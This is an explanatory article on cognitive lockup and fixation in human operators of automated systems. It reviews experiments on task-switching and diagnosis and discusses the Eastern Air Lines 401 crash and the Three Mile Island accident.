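# Cognitive lockup and persistent mental models: why operators of automated systems fail to revise their beliefs

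## Operators, faults and mental models

Cognitive lockup is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It describes a failure in which someone supervising an automated system, such as a pilot, control-room operator or anaesthetist, settles on one problem, or one explanation of what has gone wrong, and stays with it after the evidence has changed. The term has never had a precise meaning. Some writers apply it to people who will not leave a task, and others to people who will not give up a diagnosis. It can also cover people who keep their whole picture of how a machine works despite observations that contradict it. Which meaning a writer intends matters because a remedy for one of these failures may not help with another.

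### The operator's job

An operator is a person who monitors an automated system, sets its goals and handles its faults. Engineers call this work supervisory control. In *Mental Workload, Mental Models, and Supervisory Control*, the psychologist Neville Moray dates the term's public launch to a NATO meeting that Gunnar Johannsen and Thomas Sheridan organised in 1976. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe an operator who sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer. The computer closes the control loop, which means that it measures the process through its own sensors and corrects it through its own motors and valves. Power plants and modern aircraft both work this way.

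Sheridan gives the operator five roles: programming the automation, learning how the system behaves, monitoring its state, taking over when the automation cannot cope, and planning longer-term goals. Moray notes that only monitoring has to go on more or less all the time.

Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a review for the US Office of Naval Research, describes monitoring as a kind of search. Every variable has a target value and a tolerable error around it, and the operator scans the displays for any variable outside that range. A large power station may have thousands of displays and controls. A person can read only one instrument at a time, and can remember about three readings while continually replacing old ones with new ones.

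Detecting a fault means noticing a lasting change that the automation cannot correct. In the literature Moray reviewed, operators usually decide that something is wrong when a reading's distance from normal and the speed at which it is moving are both about one standard deviation from their usual values. Moray doubts that this threshold is constant and calls for studies of how it shifts with the stakes and the operator's instructions.

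Diagnosis is harder, because most symptoms have several possible causes and the evidence is spread across the panel. The process keeps running during diagnosis, so the operator has to keep it safe, sometimes before knowing what is wrong. An anaesthetist, for example, may use a drug to raise a patient's falling blood pressure while the cause is still unknown. Both tasks draw on the same attention. Moray warns that an operator who starts to reason consciously and look up procedures can fall further behind events, and cites a flight engineer who balanced twelve sheets of paper on his lap during an emergency.

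Automation does not make this part of the job easier. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who distrusts the operator and automates everything possible leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Taking over from a malfunctioning machine therefore requires more skill than routine operation.

### A pump, a valve and a light

In an invented plant, water flows through a pump and then a valve into a tank. A light on the panel shows the valve's position, and a gauge shows the flow into the tank. Automation runs the plant while an operator watches it. When the flow drops, the operator concludes that the valve is stuck partly closed, but the pump is actually failing.

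The stuck valve is a reasonable first guess. A half-closed valve and a weak pump both reduce the flow, so the operator cannot tell from the drop in flow alone which is at fault. Other observations might distinguish them. A light showing the valve fully open would be contrary evidence, meaning an observation that is less likely if the operator's belief is true than if a rival belief is true. It would not be conclusive, since lights fail too. Whichever part is at fault, the tank must not run dry, so the operator may decide to draw less water from it before investigating further.

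### Mental model and situation assessment

The operator holds two kinds of belief. A mental model is a person's lasting beliefs about how a system works, which the person uses to predict and explain what it does. Here it includes the order of the parts (pump, valve, tank) and the expectation that closing the valve cuts the flow. A situation assessment is a belief about what state the system is in now and why. "The valve is stuck" is a situation assessment, and more specifically a diagnosis, because it gives the cause of a fault. The operator formed this assessment a few minutes ago, but had the mental model before the flow dropped and will still have it next week.

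An operator who understands the plumbing perfectly may still blame the wrong component for a fault. An operator with a wrong mental model may also diagnose a fault correctly. For example, one who believes that a pump either runs or stops, with nothing in between, will attribute every partial loss of flow to the valve, and will be right whenever the valve is the cause. A run of correct diagnoses is therefore poor evidence that the operator's mental model is correct.

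Two books titled *Mental Models* came out in 1983, and they use the term in different senses. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird used it to explain reasoning. In his account, people who hear a set of premises build a small model of the situation in their minds and check what holds in it. Such a model lasts about as long as the problem, so it is closer to the process of assessing a situation. In a chapter of the other book, edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, Donald Norman used the term for people's beliefs about the devices they use. He found these beliefs incomplete, unstable and mixed with superstition. Some users of pocket calculators, for instance, pressed the clear key several times when once would do. Norman's sense is closer to an operator's lasting beliefs.

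Knowing how to operate a system is also different from knowing how it works. A 1987 US National Research Council report, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, describes people who printed files on a university computer by typing long, nearly meaningless strings they had memorised, without any idea of what the commands did. In the report's sense, a mental model covers the system's components, how they connect and why an action has the result it has. A person can "run" the model to try out an action mentally before taking it. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, also include knowledge of a system's purpose and form, which the Council's report leaves out as little help to users. Moray, too, complained that the term is used loosely, and that it is often unclear whether "having a mental model" means anything more than knowing what to do. The pump example shows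 that it has to mean more, because an operator who has only memorised "flow low, check valve" has nothing to reason with once the valve turns out to be fine.

Moray's own 1980 definition was statistical. A model is an internal representation of patterns in the world, good enough to predict what comes next from a small sample of readings, and its owner may be unable to put much of it into words. The evidence came partly from eye movements recorded while people watched four voltmeters whose needles fluctuated at different rates, in work by John Senders and colleagues. Beginners scanned the meters in many different patterns. After some hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as information theory prescribes, which is twice per cycle of the fastest fluctuation in its signal, though they could not have described this schedule. Moray concluded that they had learned the statistics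 of each meter and that this knowledge guided their eye movements.

Moray reports a calculation by Baron and Berliner that shows how much control depends on the controller's internal model of the process. They took a mathematical model of an ideal human controller and degraded it in various ways. Clumsy movements and a mistaken assumption about how fast the process fluctuates did little harm, but a wrong internal model caused large errors. The result concerns a simulated controller and manual control, so it applies to a control-room supervisor only by analogy, but it led Moray to suggest that training should aim at good models rather than directly at correct behaviour. In his later theory, however, an operator's model is always a simplified copy of the system, so even a good one is incomplete.

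### Three ways to be stuck, and one name

With these terms in hand, the failures come apart:

- Lockup on a task is staying with one fault when a more urgent one needs attention. The operator goes on working at the valve while a boiler overheats elsewhere in the plant.
- Fixation is keeping a situation assessment despite opportunities to revise it. The light shows the valve open, and the operator decides that the light must be broken and goes on trying to free the valve.
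- A persistent mental model is one whose structure survives observations that contradict it. The operator eventually finds the weak pump, has it replaced, and still believes that pumps either run or stop.

They can occur separately. The operator in the last case gave up the wrong diagnosis but kept the wrong mental model. An operator who hurries to the boiler has escaped lockup on a task, but may return an hour later as sure about the valve as before.

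The term "lock up" goes back at least to Moray's 1980 report, which first uses it to describe attention. Moray had read accounts by Ruffell Smith and by Wiener of airline crews in trouble, and was struck that many of these crews acted very badly even though they did not seem overloaded. Time was not especially short, and the controls were not especially hard to handle. Moray wrote that once supervisors become consciously concerned with an abnormal situation, they tend to "lock up" and take in information from only a small part of the panel. The proposed explanation is that readings in a plant are linked, so an abnormal value in one place makes abnormal values likely in certain others, and a good diagnostician looks there first. But this habit also keeps the operator from looking at the rest of the panel, where an unrelated fault can grow unseen. Moray suggested that the automation might track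 where operators were looking and detect when they were stuck in a poor pattern. Ten pages later, the report describes "locking up" on a single critical variable, this time because people gather evidence about a doubtful reading sample by sample until they feel sure of it.

Moray argued that after a wrong diagnosis, an operator turns to less and less relevant displays, and his "known unwillingness to change his hypotheses" then leads to a breakdown of control. One piece of evidence was an experiment by William Rouse on fault-finding in logic networks. People made good use of the network's layout for their first guess about where a fault lay, but they were poor at changing that guess as later evidence came in, even with a display in front of them. Moray found this odd, because people who forget readings within seconds ought to be free of their early impressions.

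This evidence was early and indirect. Moray acknowledges that there was very little direct research on supervisory control and that most of the review extrapolates from conventional laboratory studies. Operators also do not normally get stuck. Flight crews in Ruffell Smith's study made an error about once every five minutes on average, but Moray interprets the wider evidence as showing that operators usually notice their mistakes and correct them before they harm the system.

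The full phrase "cognitive lockup" came later, and its first appearance in print is uncertain. One candidate is a chapter by Moray in Rasmussen and Rouse's *Human Detection and Diagnosis of System Failures* (1981), the papers of a NATO symposium at Roskilde, Denmark, in August 1980. SKYbrary's *Cognitive Lockup* (2024), an entry in an online reference on flight safety, gives the definition now current in aviation, which is the tendency of operators to deal with disturbances one after another. It credits this definition to Moray and Rotenberg's 1989 experiment on simulated faults, and adds that pilots are reluctant to leave the current task even for one of higher priority.

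That is lockup on a task, though some researchers leave priority out of their definition. *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a news report on a paper in the journal *Human Factors*, describes lockup as focusing longer on a first failure than on the ones that follow. Spending longer on the first failure is not in itself a mistake, since that failure might be harder or more dangerous than the others.

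Researchers who study accidents in hospitals and nuclear plants also call fixation "cognitive lockup" or, more rarely, "cognitive hysteresis". In their usage, a person can be attending to the right problem and still be stuck, because they have not revised their belief about its cause.

The term "cognitive lockup" applies more loosely to mental models. Researchers tend to describe these models as persistent or stable, and some of them study people who are not operators. Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, followed non-technical office workers for six weeks as they came to understand an intelligent system. In the 1980 report, Moray describes a model as "constantly changing under the impact of new information", which leaves little room for models that persist. On this account, the operator's hypotheses resist change while the model keeps up with events. That does not describe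 an operator who replaces the pump but learns nothing about pumps.

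## Staying with one fault while a worse one develops

Lockup on a task can occur only when two problems overlap and the second is more urgent than the first. If the faults occur far enough apart, or if neither gets much worse while the operator handles the other, dealing with them in turn is sensible.

To someone watching the operator, cognitive lockup can look the same as attentional tunnelling, in which attention narrows onto one task until signals about anything else fail to register. An operator who hears the boiler alarm and makes the bad choice to free the valve first is showing lockup in the strict sense. If the operator never takes in the alarm, the failure is tunnelling. Researchers cannot tell the two apart if they measure only how late the operator responds. Lewis and Gutzwiller (2023), in *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment*, found one trigger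 for tunnelling. When participants had just failed a task, and it came up again alongside a competing one, they did worse on the competing task than they did after a success. The effect faded as the delay grew. An operator whose first repair has just failed may therefore be less able to notice a second fault for a few seconds.

The other related concept is plan continuation, which means carrying on with a plan that no longer fits the conditions. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, applies the word "lockup" to pilots who continue an unstable approach, one in which the aircraft's speed, position or rate of descent is outside safe limits. If the approach is not stable by about 1,000 feet above the ground, the pilot should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The pilot has one task, landing, and needs to give it up, so plan continuation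 can occur without a second fault competing for attention. Unlike fixation, neither tunnelling nor plan continuation requires a wrong diagnosis.

### Experiments with overlapping faults

*Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) describes a 1989 experiment by Moray and Rotenberg in which participants supervised a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant, a system of heated, flowing liquid, with four subsystems. In one scenario, a single subsystem failed. In another, a second fault began in a different subsystem before anyone could have dealt with the first, and participants turned to it much later than they had turned to the first.

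Moray and Rotenberg, who studied participants' eye movements as well as their actions, attributed the delay to people's limited capacity to process information. But people can look at a gauge without taking in what it means, so eye movements alone cannot show whether participants had understood that a second subsystem was failing.

In the next experiments, reported in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, Kerstholt, Passenier and Schuffel (1994) asked 24 second-year students at a maritime institute to supervise four independent subsystems of a ship: navigation, propulsion, electricity and cargo. When a subsystem drifted from its proper state, the student had to request information and work out the cause before correcting the problem. The researchers varied how many disturbances occurred at once and how often each subsystem failed. The students dealt with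 disturbances one at a time and, while diagnosing one, neglected to monitor the other subsystems.

*The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, a 1996 journal article by the same three researchers and Houttuin, reports that most participants did not stabilise a newly failing subsystem, although the task allowed it and it would have given them time to finish their current diagnosis. This is stronger evidence of a problem than a slow response to a second fault, because stabilising would have helped with both faults. It still does not separate lockup from tunnelling, because participants had largely stopped looking and could not stabilise a subsystem without noticing that it was failing. They also differed greatly in their strategies and in how well they reasoned.

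Kerstholt and Passenier returned to the subject in 2000 with *Fault management in supervisory control*, which reports two experiments with maritime students. In the first, 39 students diagnosed disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms changed how often students checked the subsystems and increased the time they took to solve a problem. The students again tended to deal with disturbances one at a time, which hurt their performance when faults spread. Kerstholt and Passenier call this "tunnel vision", although they describe students handling faults one after another rather than failing to see them.

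The second experiment gave each of 30 students one of two support tools. Students using the interactive tool had to enter the symptoms before it recommended an action, while the automatic tool gave the correct action directly. Both tools gave the same advice, but students with the automatic tool took more wrong actions. Once the tools were removed, both groups performed equally well, though students who had used the interactive tool diagnosed faults in a more structured way. The experiment tested how well people diagnose a fault, not how readily they leave it for another, but it suggests that operators may make poor use of a correct recommendation when they did no work to get it.

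### Four candidate causes

None of this explained why people stay with one fault. In *Sticking to plans*, Meij (2004) tested several possible reasons with a computer simulation of fires on a ship. Kerstholt co-supervised this doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Participants had to detect each fire, diagnose it and select a treatment, and a second fire could break out while they were dealing with the first. In *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, Schreuder and Mioch (2011) compared Meij's results with four explanations.

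Kerstholt and Passenier's favoured explanation was poor situation awareness, meaning a weak grasp of what is happening across the whole system. Because automation takes operators out of the routine running of a plant, they may lose track of how its subsystems are linked. Accident research gives this some support. Jones and Endsley (1996) found that many flight accidents caused by poor awareness involved a failure to observe plainly available information. But Meij's participants detected the second fire and left it burning until they had put out the first, so failure to monitor cannot explain lockup in Meij's task, though it may well explain some of what happened in Kerstholt's.

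Workload is another possible explanation. Neerincx (2003) proposed that workload depends on how much of the available time the tasks fill, how many different tasks the person has to switch between, and how much conscious reasoning the tasks demand. Neerincx expected lockup when the first two were high. But when Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman (2006) put people through simulated emergencies on a ship, overloaded participants did not know what to do and switched between tasks more often than the best strategy required. Meij made the first fire harder to diagnose, reasoning that this would use up the mental resources needed for switching, but it made no difference to the degree of lockup.

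Since Jersild's experiments in 1927, psychologists have known that people are slower and less accurate just after changing tasks than when they repeat one. Some attribute this to a bottleneck in the mind that lets through one decision at a time. Others, including Meyer and Kieras, hold that people can flexibly control when a second task proceeds, so part of the delay is strategic. Either way, an operator might stay with a fault because the drawbacks of leaving it seem too great. Meij found that lockup fell when the benefit of switching obviously outweighed the drawbacks, but it did not disappear, and the drawbacks had to be disproportionately small before participants would leave the first fire.

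That imbalance led Meij to the fourth explanation, a biased decision. On this view, people notice the second problem and have the capacity to deal with it, but they misjudge what they would gain by switching. Meij suspected that the bias came from how close the current task was to completion and how much time, money or effort a person had already put into it. When prior investment was high, lockup became more likely if the task was nearly done, but people tended to abandon the task if much of it remained. The second result fits poorly with the familiar idea of sunk costs, which holds that investment should keep people on a task however much of it remains. Meij suggested that heavy investment had left participants feeling short of time, and that this pressure made them finish tasks that were nearly done and drop the others. The thesis did not test time pressure directly.

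### Fighting fires against the clock

Schreuder and Mioch ran that test with 46 experienced computer users, none of them operators. They included university students, staff and trainees of the Dutch research institute TNO, and six present or former members of a Rotterdam hockey club. To put out a fire, a participant asked up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone was injured or whether oil was burning, and used a printed decision tree to pick one of seven actions. The system froze for four seconds after each question about a normal fire and for seven seconds after a wrong action. Urgent fires had their own symbol, and the system froze for only one second after each question about them. Participants gained one point for putting out a normal fire and lost one if they failed; for an urgent fire, they gained or lost three. The highest scorer won 20 euros.

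In every test scenario, an urgent fire broke out while the participant was dealing with a normal one, either after one question or after three questions out of four. Schreuder and Mioch counted these points as 25% and 75% completion of the first task, though the 25% is approximate because in one condition the normal fire needed only three questions. They also varied the time limit on the normal fire. A limit of 55 seconds left enough time to switch, put out the urgent fire and come back. A limit of 20 or 25 seconds was barely enough for the normal fire alone, which took about 19 or 22 seconds. Each participant met all four combinations twice, in random order among 17 other scenarios that disguised the purpose of the experiment.

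Participants finished the normal fire first in 43% of scenarios when it was 75% dealt with, but in only 11% when it was 25% dealt with. They were also slower to switch at the later stage, taking 5.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 at the earlier one. They responded to the first fire in a scenario within 1.1 seconds.

The scoring shows what staying cost. Schreuder and Mioch gave the urgent fire a deadline of 13 or 17 seconds, so that anyone who finished the normal fire first was bound to lose the urgent one. For a participant who made no other mistakes, the scores were:

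| Choice when the urgent fire appears | Generous limit on normal fire | Tight limit, normal fire 75% done |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at once | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Finish the normal fire first | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

So switching was worth six points in one case and four in the other. But participants could not see the whole table. The screen showed a timer for the normal fire but not for the urgent one, because visible deadlines would have made switching look more attractive in some conditions than in others. A participant could reasonably hope to put out both fires.

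How reasonable that hope was depends on the time limit. If *p* is the participant's estimate of the chance that the urgent fire can still be saved after the normal one is out, finishing first has an expected score of 1 + 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2. Under the tight limit, with the normal fire nearly out, this exceeds the 2 points from switching whenever *p* is above two-thirds. A confident participant therefore had a good reason to stay, as Schreuder and Mioch acknowledge. The prize may have strengthened that reason, since only the top score won anything, which rewards gambling. Under the generous limit, however, switching was worth 4 points, which finishing first could match only if the participant was certain of saving both fires. Since participants finished first about as often under either limit, the gamble cannot be the main explanation of the completion effect.

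Another difficulty, harder to remove, is that a nearly complete task would also be over soon. At 75%, the participant had one question left and a freeze of four seconds, whereas at 25% there could be three questions and twelve seconds. Staying to finish therefore delayed the response to the urgent fire much less at 75%, and participants may have been judging the delay rather than feeling drawn to complete what they had begun. Earlier work on completion by Conlon and Garland (1993) and Boehne and Paese (2000) concerned decisions about unfinished projects, where the pull to finish was strongest at 90%. Singh cites the same experiments to support a claim about pilots, although the experiments did not involve any.

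Participants improved with experience, finishing the lesser fire first in 34% of scenarios on their first attempt at each combination and in 21% on their second. They did not see their scores until the end, but those who stayed with the lesser fire could see the urgent one burn down, and Schreuder and Mioch think that they learned from it. If so, some of the lockup on the first attempt came from not knowing how little time an urgent fire allowed. The effect of task completion was still significant on the second attempt, so this ignorance does not explain all of the lockup.

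Schreuder and Mioch suggest that their results apply to people in general, reasoning that people solve well-defined problems with general-purpose rules of thumb. A half-hour session with young, mostly highly educated volunteers cannot test that assumption. The experiment does show that people will often finish a lesser problem that is nearly done, even when they have seen a more urgent one and been told that it is worth three times as much.

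### Time pressure and the price of a switch

The time limit did not affect how often participants finished the first fire or how quickly they switched. It also did not strengthen the completion effect, which counts against Meij's suggestion about prior investment. Singh's review is inconsistent about time pressure. One passage reports a significant increase in lockup under high time constraints, while two others report that time pressure alone had no such effect. The experiment supports the two passages that report no effect. Still, the tight limit gave participants a reason to finish the normal fire first when it was 75% done, which should have made them do so more often. If time pressure also pushed some people to switch, the two influences could have cancelled out.

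A year earlier, Mioch and colleagues had built time pressure into a computer model of lockup. The model was part of HUMAN, a European project that simulated flight crews in order to predict their errors while a cockpit was still in design. The simulated pilot has several goals, each with a priority that an expert sets in advance and that rises the longer the goal waits. The pilot leaves the current goal only when another goal's priority exceeds the current one by more than a margin, the task-switch cost:

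task-switch cost = starting value × (time pressure + number of active goals)

Time pressure is the time a task requires divided by the time available for it. A task that needs 25 seconds and has 100 seconds available has a time pressure of 0.25. The program treats values below 0.75 as zero, on the theory that people become overloaded only at around that point. It recalculates time pressure every 50 milliseconds.

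Suppose the starting value is 1 and the current goal has a priority of 5. With two active goals and plenty of time, the switch cost is 2, so the other goal needs a priority above 7. If time pressure on the current goal rises to 0.8, the threshold rises to 7.8. With four active goals and the same time pressure, it rises to 9.8. In this formula each additional goal adds 1 to the threshold, so a pilot with many active goals needs a higher-priority goal to switch tasks than a pilot with few goals and a tight deadline.

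A simulated pilot does eventually switch, because neglected goals gain priority. Singh recounts a HUMAN scenario in which a pilot is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine fails. The pilot recognises the failure but keeps watching the storm. This lockup lasts until the failure has grown more urgent and the pilot turns to the engine.

The formula states precisely the idea that a penalty for switching keeps people on their current task. But the simulation delays switching because its designers built in that penalty, so the delay is not evidence that real pilots have one. Mioch and colleagues took most of their values from the literature and were still testing them. They left out task difficulty because of Meij's negative result. They also left out how much of the task was complete, the only factor that mattered in the fire experiment.

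Some support for the model came from pilots. The 2011 conference paper *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* reports an experiment that measured how long 16 pilots in a realistic flight simulator took to start a new, high-priority task. Time pressure and a larger number of tasks both appeared to make lockup more likely. Time pressure had made no difference in the fire experiment, but that was run on a laptop with only two fires at a time and fixed deadlines. Schreuder and Mioch had warned that deadlines which change as events unfold might have a different effect, so time pressure may still matter in a busy cockpit. However, a pilot with many tasks will take longer to reach a new one even without lockup, so a delay doesn't necessarily show reluctance to leave the old task. The sample was also small, and the paper calls the phenomenon "rarely observable", so the conflict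 with the fire experiment remains unresolved.

### Working memory

People differ in how badly they lock up, as Kerstholt's group had noticed. Jipp (2016), in *Reaction times to consecutive automation failures*, asked whether differences in mental ability explain this. Eighty-five participants monitored automated aircraft functions. According to *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators*, they were students, and the autopilot failed first, followed by one of three simulated engines. Separate standardised tests measured each person's working memory, which holds and manipulates information over short periods, and their ability to sustain attention.

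Participants reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster to both, with a small advantage on the first failure and a larger one on the second. Jipp concludes that employers could reduce lockup by selecting operators for these abilities and by training people who are weaker in them.

Jipp's result can be reconciled with Meij's rejection of Moray and Rotenberg's view that lockup comes from limited capacity, because Meij and Jipp tested different things. Meij made the first task harder for everyone and found no increase in lockup, which counts against the idea that a demanding diagnosis leaves too little capacity for a switch. Jipp compared individuals, using a measure of working memory that included flexibility in controlling one's own thinking. People with more of this flexibility may find switching easier.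 If so, the result fits the switching-cost explanation at least as well as the limited-capacity one.

The two also measured different behaviour. A slow reaction to the engine failure could come from noticing it late, or from seeing it and deciding to finish with the autopilot first. Only the second is a biased decision, and reaction times cannot distinguish between them. Jipp's result is also a correlation, so it does not show that training working memory would reduce lockup. The safest reading is that ability affects how fast people respond to a second fault, while Meij's experiments and the fire experiment better explain why people who have already seen it delay dealing with it.

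The two accounts lead to different remedies. If capacity is the problem, a cockpit should lighten the pilot's load. Schreuder and Mioch argue instead for tools that direct the pilot to the most urgent task. They add that a pilot who has nearly finished a task may ignore such a tool, so it would also have to counter the urge to finish. Jipp also suggests that automation should rank failures by priority and give the operator the ranking.

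### Eastern Air Lines 401

Writers on lockup usually illustrate it with the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 near Miami on 29 December 1972. As the aircraft came in to land, the crew received a warning of a problem with the landing gear. They broke off the landing and engaged the autopilot. All three crew members, and a fourth person in the cockpit's spare seat, became absorbed in solving the problem while the aircraft descended. The crew did not respond to a low-altitude alarm or a remark from an air traffic controller, and most of the people on board died in the crash.

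Schreuder and Mioch say the crew ignored warnings about a more urgent problem because another one occupied them. Singh, drawing on a study by Johnston, thinks the accident may be a better example of distraction and failure to detect a critical change. The official finding supports Singh's reading. SKYbrary quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board as concluding that preoccupation with the gear's indicating system distracted the crew from their instruments and "allowed the descent to go unnoticed".

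If the crew didn't notice the descent, they never weighed it against the landing gear problem. In that case, the accident was attentional tunnelling rather than lockup in the strict sense, and the autopilot's poor feedback may have contributed. The experiments would also explain less about the accident, because Meij's participants knew about the second fire and left it, and the bias towards finishing a nearly completed task concerns a choice between two known problems. A tool that ranked the faults would have helped only if it had first made the crew notice the descent.

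## Keeping a diagnosis after the evidence has changed

The crew of Flight 401 did not notice that they were descending. In other accidents, people looked at the decisive readings but found a reason to discount each one and kept their original belief. This error, called fixation, can occur with just a single fault.

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, a review for the US Department of Defense, describe fixation as starting from a sensible judgement. The first assessment fits the partial information available early in an incident. The incident then develops unexpectedly, and people miss the new evidence, discount it or reinterpret it until it seems to fit. To count as fixation, the belief has to persist for some time despite opportunities to revise it. These opportunities are cues that people saw or could have seen, and that would have led them to rethink if they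 had interpreted them properly.

In the hypothetical plant, an operator who blames the valve for ten seconds and then checks the pump has not fixated. An operator with a wrong diagnosis has not fixated either if the panel gives no sign of where the fault lies, because that operator has had no chance to discover the error.

Woods and colleagues also apply the term to a course of action that people fail to revise. That usage would include plan continuation, so it is clearer to keep the term for beliefs.

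The definition requires that the operator had an opportunity to revise the diagnosis, which is hard to judge. Someone has to decide afterwards which cue should have alerted the operator, and people who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how clear the warnings were.

### Three patterns

De Keyser and Woods (1990) observed three patterns of behaviour in fixated operators, which *Behind Human Error* describes:

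- **"This and nothing else."** The operator sticks to one explanation or strategy, repeating the same action or rechecking the same reading. In the plant, the operator frees the valve, sees no change in the flow, and frees it again. People often notice that they are getting nowhere and still don't change their approach.
- **"Everything but that."** The operator has many hypotheses but never considers the correct one. He or she tries the valve, then looks for a leak, then suspects the power supply, and never thinks of the pump. From outside, this looks incoherent.
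- **"Everything is O.K."** The operator does not react to the change at all. The flow is low and the tank is emptying, but the operator decides that the gauge is playing up again.

The second pattern does not fit the definition well, because the operator gives up one diagnosis after another. Throughout, the operator keeps assuming that the pump is fine, perhaps without ever having put this into words.

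None of the patterns proves fixation by itself. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa (2002), in *Is Overcoming of Fixation Possible?*, point out that doing nothing is correct when nothing is wrong, so an observer can call inaction fixation only by knowing more about the situation than the operator does. Woods and colleagues similarly note that false alarms are common in many systems and that a good diagnostician has to ignore some of them.

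Van der Vlugt and Wieringa also question the usual explanation that fixation comes from limited mental capacity. Several studies had found more fixation in complex situations and under time pressure, but it also occurs in simple situations. Meij's fire experiments raised a similar doubt about whether limited capacity explains lockup on a task.

### Garden-path problems

Fixation is more likely in garden-path problems, where the early cues point strongly to a plausible but wrong answer and the later cues, which are usually weaker, point to the right one. Woods and colleagues take the idea from Johnson, Moen and Thompson (1988), who argued that people go wrong on such problems because they use a method that works most of the time on a kind of problem it does not suit, not because they lack knowledge.

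A calculation with invented numbers shows why these problems are hard. Suppose the operator starts out thinking that a stuck valve and a weak pump are equally likely. A grinding noise then comes from near the valve, and this noise is nine times as likely if the valve is stuck as if the pump is weak. The odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of the valve. Each later observation is twice as likely if the pump is at fault:

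| Contrary observations so far | Odds, valve to pump |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 9 to 2 |
| 2 | 9 to 4 |
| 3 | 9 to 8 |
| 4 | 9 to 16 |

An operator who weighs everything correctly will still blame the valve after three contrary observations and change the diagnosis only at the fourth, while one who dismisses each observation as a sensor fault will keep the odds at 9 to 1 in favor of the valve indefinitely. Until the fourth observation, the two may behave the same way. The table's figures hold only if the observations are independent. If all four come from one faulty sensor, they count as little more than one observation, and the operator is right to keep the first diagnosis.

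The second operator's mistake is to judge each cue alone. Each cue is weak enough to explain away, and the operator then forgets it, so the evidence against the diagnosis never accumulates.

### Ignorance, lost awareness and confirmation bias

Unlike an ignorant person, a fixated person has the knowledge to make the right diagnosis but does not apply it, and the answer seems obvious once someone points it out. In a dissertation on operating room crises, *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph (2003) linked doctors' failures to limits in reflection and communication rather than to weak technical knowledge. If that is right, more teaching about rare diseases would do little to prevent fixation.

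Fixation also differs from a loss of situation awareness, though some writers treat them as the same. Aircraft-carrier crews say that someone who no longer has a coherent picture of what is happening or where it is heading is "losing the bubble". A fixated person has a coherent but wrong picture. Woods and colleagues see the two as opposite risks, because people who keep shifting their attention may never form a full picture, while those who keep it in one place may miss the reading that would have changed theirs. In 1994, they described how practitioners balance these risks as "largely unstudied".

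Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight, is one possible cause of fixation. Woods and colleagues suggest others. Operators may not shift their attention to the right display, may be unable to think of another hypothesis, or may prefer a single cause when there are really two. An operator who has never considered the pump may keep blaming the valve because they have no other explanation in mind, even if they aren't favouring evidence for the valve.

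### Three Mile Island

The standard example of fixation is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the official inquiry, reconstructs the accident in detail.

In this kind of plant, water carries heat from the reactor core to steam generators. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of water with steam above, keeps the reactor's water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens. If that valve sticks open, operators can stop the leak by closing a second valve, called the block valve.

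Just after four in the morning, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Within seconds the reactor had shut itself down and the pressure was falling again. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the panel led the operators to believe that the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

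The water level also misled the operators, who judged how much water was in the whole system by the level in the pressurizer. This level and the pressure normally rise and fall together, but now the pressure was dropping while the level rose. At first the level rose because pumps were adding water faster than it escaped. A few minutes later, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so it was filling even though the system as a whole was losing water.

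Two emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators' training had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. They switched off one pump, cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, and began draining water out. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

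Over the next hour or so, contrary evidence accumulated:

| Time | What the operators could observe | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe from the relief valve was hot, at up to 285°F. One procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. | They thought the pipe was hot because a valve had been leaking for some time and the relief valve had just opened. |
| 4:11 | An alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. | They did not know where the water came from, and later stopped the pumps that were emptying the sump. |
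| About 4:20 | The temperature and pressure in the building rose quickly. | They turned on fans and cooling equipment. |
| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core, a sign of steam there. | They did not recognise what this meant. |
| After 5:00 | The pumps that circulated water through the core shook violently. | They feared that the pumps would break, and switched off all four by about 5:40. |

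The response to the hot drain pipe is the clearest case of fixation. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered a reading of about 230°F and took it for heat left over from when the valve had opened. That explanation was reasonable five minutes into the accident, but leftover heat fades, so it became less plausible the longer the pipe stayed hot. Most of the other responses were attempts to manage a symptom. Operators have to manage symptoms while a diagnosis is uncertain, but doing so can make each one seem dealt with, so that nobody asks what connects them.

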